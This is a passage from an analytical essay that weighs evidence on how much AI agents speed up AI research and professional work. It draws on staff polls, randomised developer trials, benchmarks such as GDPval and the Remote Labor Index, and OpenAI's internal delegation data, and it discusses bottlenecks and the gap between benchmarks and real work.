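Cotra raises the requirement to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that this is close to the result of the staff polls. But the polls are weak evidence. Staff voted informally on Slack with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Todd also points to an earlier METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The staff's estimate for Mythos was 2.5 times Greenblatt's. Dividing the October figure by 2.5 as well gives 4.8, which implies overall progress of about 1.6 times the old rate. That is still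 a substantial effect, but smaller than METR's attribution suggests.

Another estimate is based on the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as large in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) inferred from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagreed. The estimate assumes that the code was as good and as concise as before.

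### Where compute could stop the loop

In Cotra's formula, more labour speeds up research without limit, though by less and less. The forecast is very different if research speed is instead 2/(1/labour + 1/compute), with labour and compute both starting at 1. Nine times as much labour then makes research only 1.8 times as fast, and even unlimited labour can't make it more than twice as fast, because researchers end up waiting for chips.

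Davidson argues that the recent speed-up is evidence against bottlenecks this strong. If methods at Anthropic really are improving about three times as fast without faster growth in compute, the speed-up can't be limited to two times. But the evidence so far doesn't rule out a limit of five or ten times. Davidson therefore became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would keep accelerating afterwards.

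Some methods may also work only at larger scales. Researchers can't find or test those on small models, so they must wait until the company can afford a bigger training run. Agents add to the demand for chips. An OpenAI graph, as dprkay reads it, shows that token spending by heavy users among the company's researchers doubled in about five weeks in the summer of 2026, to $7,500 a day. Even if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of that, dprkay thinks spending can double only a few more times before it becomes unsustainable. A company could make agents more efficient, but the computing power they use still wouldn't be available for experiments or training.

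According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. METR also reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that it was starting to. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether METR expects compute to stay sufficient once agents take on more of the work.

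## Do the gains carry over from tests to real work?

METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled applies to well-specified tasks, and much paid work isn't well specified. Agents can fall short in real work in two ways, and these lead to very different forecasts.

AI agents may perform worse on real work than on benchmarks but improve just as fast on both. Suppose agents can handle real tasks only a tenth as long as the benchmark tasks they can handle, and both lengths double every 3.6 months. Performance on real work would then stay about a year behind performance on benchmarks (log₂ 10 × 3.6 months). If agents instead improve more slowly at real work, the lag would grow every year. Telling these cases apart takes repeated measurements, because a single one shows only how large the gap is at that time.

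### Developers working with and without AI

The best-known evidence of a gap is a METR trial that ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved them 20%.

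This trial measured a level at one moment, with early-2025 tools and people who probably had less to gain than most, since they already knew the code. It couldn't show whether later models helped more. METR therefore began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gave these results in February:

| Group | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
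|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

The second trial's estimates suggest that the returning developers went from being slowed down by AI to being sped up in less than a year, but both intervals include no effect. METR also considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

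Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks where AI helps out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 14%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Timing the tasks also became harder, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI.

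METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw figures, which is convincing because most of the known selection problems push the estimate down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also describes the newer tools as bringing "material acceleration". But the size of the speed-up is unknown, and developers' own estimates can't establish it, since the first trial found them wrong by about 40 percentage points.

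### The same job with two different models

A trial can avoid this problem by giving everyone AI and varying only the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants each had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further).

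People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. METR chose the task, so nobody could hold back an unsuitable one.

The pilot measures growth directly by comparing one model with a later one, but it can't show how either compares with working unaided. It covers a single task with an easily measured result, so an agent can tell at once whether a change has helped. This makes the pilot more like a benchmark than the developers' own projects were, even though people took part.

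### Office tasks and whole projects

Other researchers have an agent work alone and compare its finished work with a professional's. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as preparing a legal brief or a slide presentation, and supplied the files needed. Experts in the same field then compared the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the model's work to be as good or better. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score at launch, 47.6%. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

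The Remote Labor Index uses whole freelance projects instead. It has 240 projects from 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The average is at least 25 hours because some projects are much longer.

According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators judge whether each AI result is at least as good as a paid professional's work, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. The automation rate is the share of results that pass. Import AI (2026) dates the first score to October 2025 and the best score below to July 2026, and The Decoder gives the scores in between.

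| Agent | Automation rate | Approximate number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 39 |

Both tests require work as good as a professional's, yet GPT-5.4 scored 83% on GDPval and its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 6.3% on the other. Task length can't explain much of the gap, because GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average.

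The kind of work matters more. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, which language models produce best. The freelance projects include architecture, 3D models, animation and audio, where an agent has to use specialised software and judge the result by eye or ear. Visual errors were already a major weakness in tests of agents that use a screen.

Failures also compound across the parts of a project, as they do across the steps of a long task. If an agent has an 83% chance of doing each of ten parts acceptably, it has only about a 16% chance of doing all ten acceptably (0.83¹⁰). This figure matches Fable 5's score only by coincidence.

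The automation rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects is low but has grown quickly. It rose by 14 percentage points in about nine months, to more than six times its starting level. GDPval's best score rose by 35 points in about six months, but it didn't double. Comparing the odds of success is fairer, because odds can still change by large factors when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. The odds rose 5.4-fold on GDPval and 7.5-fold on the Remote Labor Index, which is somewhat faster per month on GDPval. However, the starting figure for the freelance projects rests on only six successes and could easily be off by half.

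Neither test covers everything a job involves. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on both to go along with real usefulness. But they point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores wouldn't mean agents could take over a profession. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, lists completing entire remote-work projects unassisted among AI's current abilities, though in July AI managed this on about one project in six.

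Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* how Epoch AI tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, as agents on work from its own office. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. This result is again about the agents' level of performance, and the standard is high, since an agent can be worth using without being good enough to hire.

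### What researchers hand over to agents

OpenAI has the best published data on real jobs over time, because it tracks how its own researchers use agents. In September 2026, OpenAI said it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the jobs researchers gave them. It grouped the jobs by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Among successful jobs estimated to take a person four to eight hours, over half had needed someone to step in at least once.

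OpenAI's November report, which used an updated method, gave the share of jobs that agents finished without any human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) has the figures:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So agents still failed, or needed help, on more than half of the jobs in both groups. By then the best models' 50% horizons on METR's tasks had passed 16 hours, so agents clearly performed worse on real work than on those tests.

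The growth is harder to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, researchers may have changed what they gave to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of jobs writing code to run finished models.

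If researchers delegated only these two kinds of job, and monitoring grew from 10% of the jobs to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring did make up a growing share of agents' work between January and August, so the concern is plausible.

Delegation can also bias the figures the other way. Researchers who find that agents handle simple jobs well will give them harder ones, and the success rate will then understate the improvement. OpenAI says that longer and higher-level jobs became more common. Grouping jobs by length corrects for the increase in length but not for the shift to higher-level jobs.

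OpenAI also has evidence that doesn't depend on rating jobs. Several teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Requests in a main technical-support channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that they moved to. People evidently found agents useful enough to ask them first, at least for troubleshooting.

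OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, agents multiply a team's output by about 1.7. By the same reasoning, the 12-fold speed-up from Anthropic's staff polls would justify giving up 92% of the team. The question was hypothetical, and colleagues supply things that agents don't, so 1.7 may be too low. But it is much closer to Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 for spring 2026 than to 12.

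The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained of "AI slop" and of agents' poor research judgement. This fits Newsroom America's report that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. The interviewees credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's coding agent Codex had helped produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings. The share could rise this steeply without an equally steep rise in ability. If Claude had already been doing a little under half of the work on many tasks, a modest improvement would have been enough for it to lead all of them.

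### Are benchmark horizons many times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's data, and similar figures from Google, to argue that the best-known AI charts are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimated benchmark horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with the length of the jobs that agents completed inside the companies. For matched models at an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier as of 1 September, the benchmark estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

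Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. One proposed reason for the gap is that benchmark designers need tasks that can be graded automatically, so they choose clearly defined tasks over messy ones.

The claim about level is right in direction, but several things inflate the ratios. Naam lists the objection that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. METR put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes in February. That horizon would have had to double every 46 days to reach 26.7 hours by September. At METR's own doubling time of 110 days, it would have reached 4.3 hours, which is about 22 times OpenAI's 12 minutes instead of 133 times.

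Naam also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI. He uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic is far ahead, comparing OpenAI's internal results with another company's best model would mix the gap between companies with the gap between tests and real work. Matching the models removes most of this problem, so 33 is a better figure to debate than 133.

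METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, and on a few jobs from METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume its own researchers, who know the code, a job it puts at 12 minutes could correspond to one to four hours on METR's scale. Dividing the ratio of 33 by 5 to 18 leaves a gap of about two to seven times. This adjustment relies on very few jobs, but it is large enough to account for most of the ratio.

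Naam's remaining objection is that researchers sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea behind an experiment is wrong, while benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 15% of delegated jobs are impossible, an agent must finish 94% of the possible ones to finish 80% overall. On a curve like Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, where β is 1, an agent reaches 80% success on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon, but reaches 94% only on tasks a sixteenth as long. The impossible jobs thus shorten the 80% horizon by 75%, but the 50% horizon by only 30%. If 20% of the jobs are impossible, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

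None of these objections by itself implies a different growth rate. If the share of impossible jobs stays the same, or if outsiders always take ten times as long as insiders, every horizon shrinks by a fixed factor and the doubling time doesn't change. The gap between tests and real work widens only if factors like these change over time.

OpenAI's two groups of jobs allow a rough check. We can take the midpoint of each group's time range on a logarithmic scale, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and find the METR-style curve that passes through both success rates.

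| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A curve through two points gives a crude estimate, and the 80% figures come from extending it well below the shortest jobs in the data. Still, October's 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply.

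At 80% success, then, Naam seems to be right that AI improved far more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is much closer to METR's 3.6 months. It grew faster than the 80% horizon because the odds of success rose more on longer jobs than on shorter ones, which made the curve of success against job length shallower. Opus 4.6's few odd failures on easy tasks had the same effect on METR's chart.

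Agents may have become more capable without becoming more dependable. Or researchers may have begun to give them vaguer jobs, more of which are impossible. That would lower success rates for jobs of every length and shorten the 80% horizon most. OpenAI's published percentages aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could do so by giving old and new agents the same sample of real jobs, as METR's pilot did with one task.

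### More code, but few more releases

Even when an agent finishes a job, its work may add little to what reaches users. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 article *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Much of this difference could arise because writing code is only part of the work behind a release. If it makes up 36% of that work, doing it 2.8 times as fast cuts the total time by 23%, which allows 30% more releases. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing it, and faster coding can create more to review. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests, and even rejected changes take time to review.

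Checking can become the slow part in research too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised fourteen others.

People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand. The time saved looks large, but the value added may be small if the researcher would never have built the dashboard without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much faster they worked.

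Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured how much of the extra coding turned into releases with the tools they studied, but their figures don't show whether that share is rising or falling as models improve. If coding is 36% of the work and nothing else gets faster, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%. Agents that also test, review and fix their own work could raise releases well beyond that, so growth in output now depends heavily on the parts of the job that are hardest to grade automatically.
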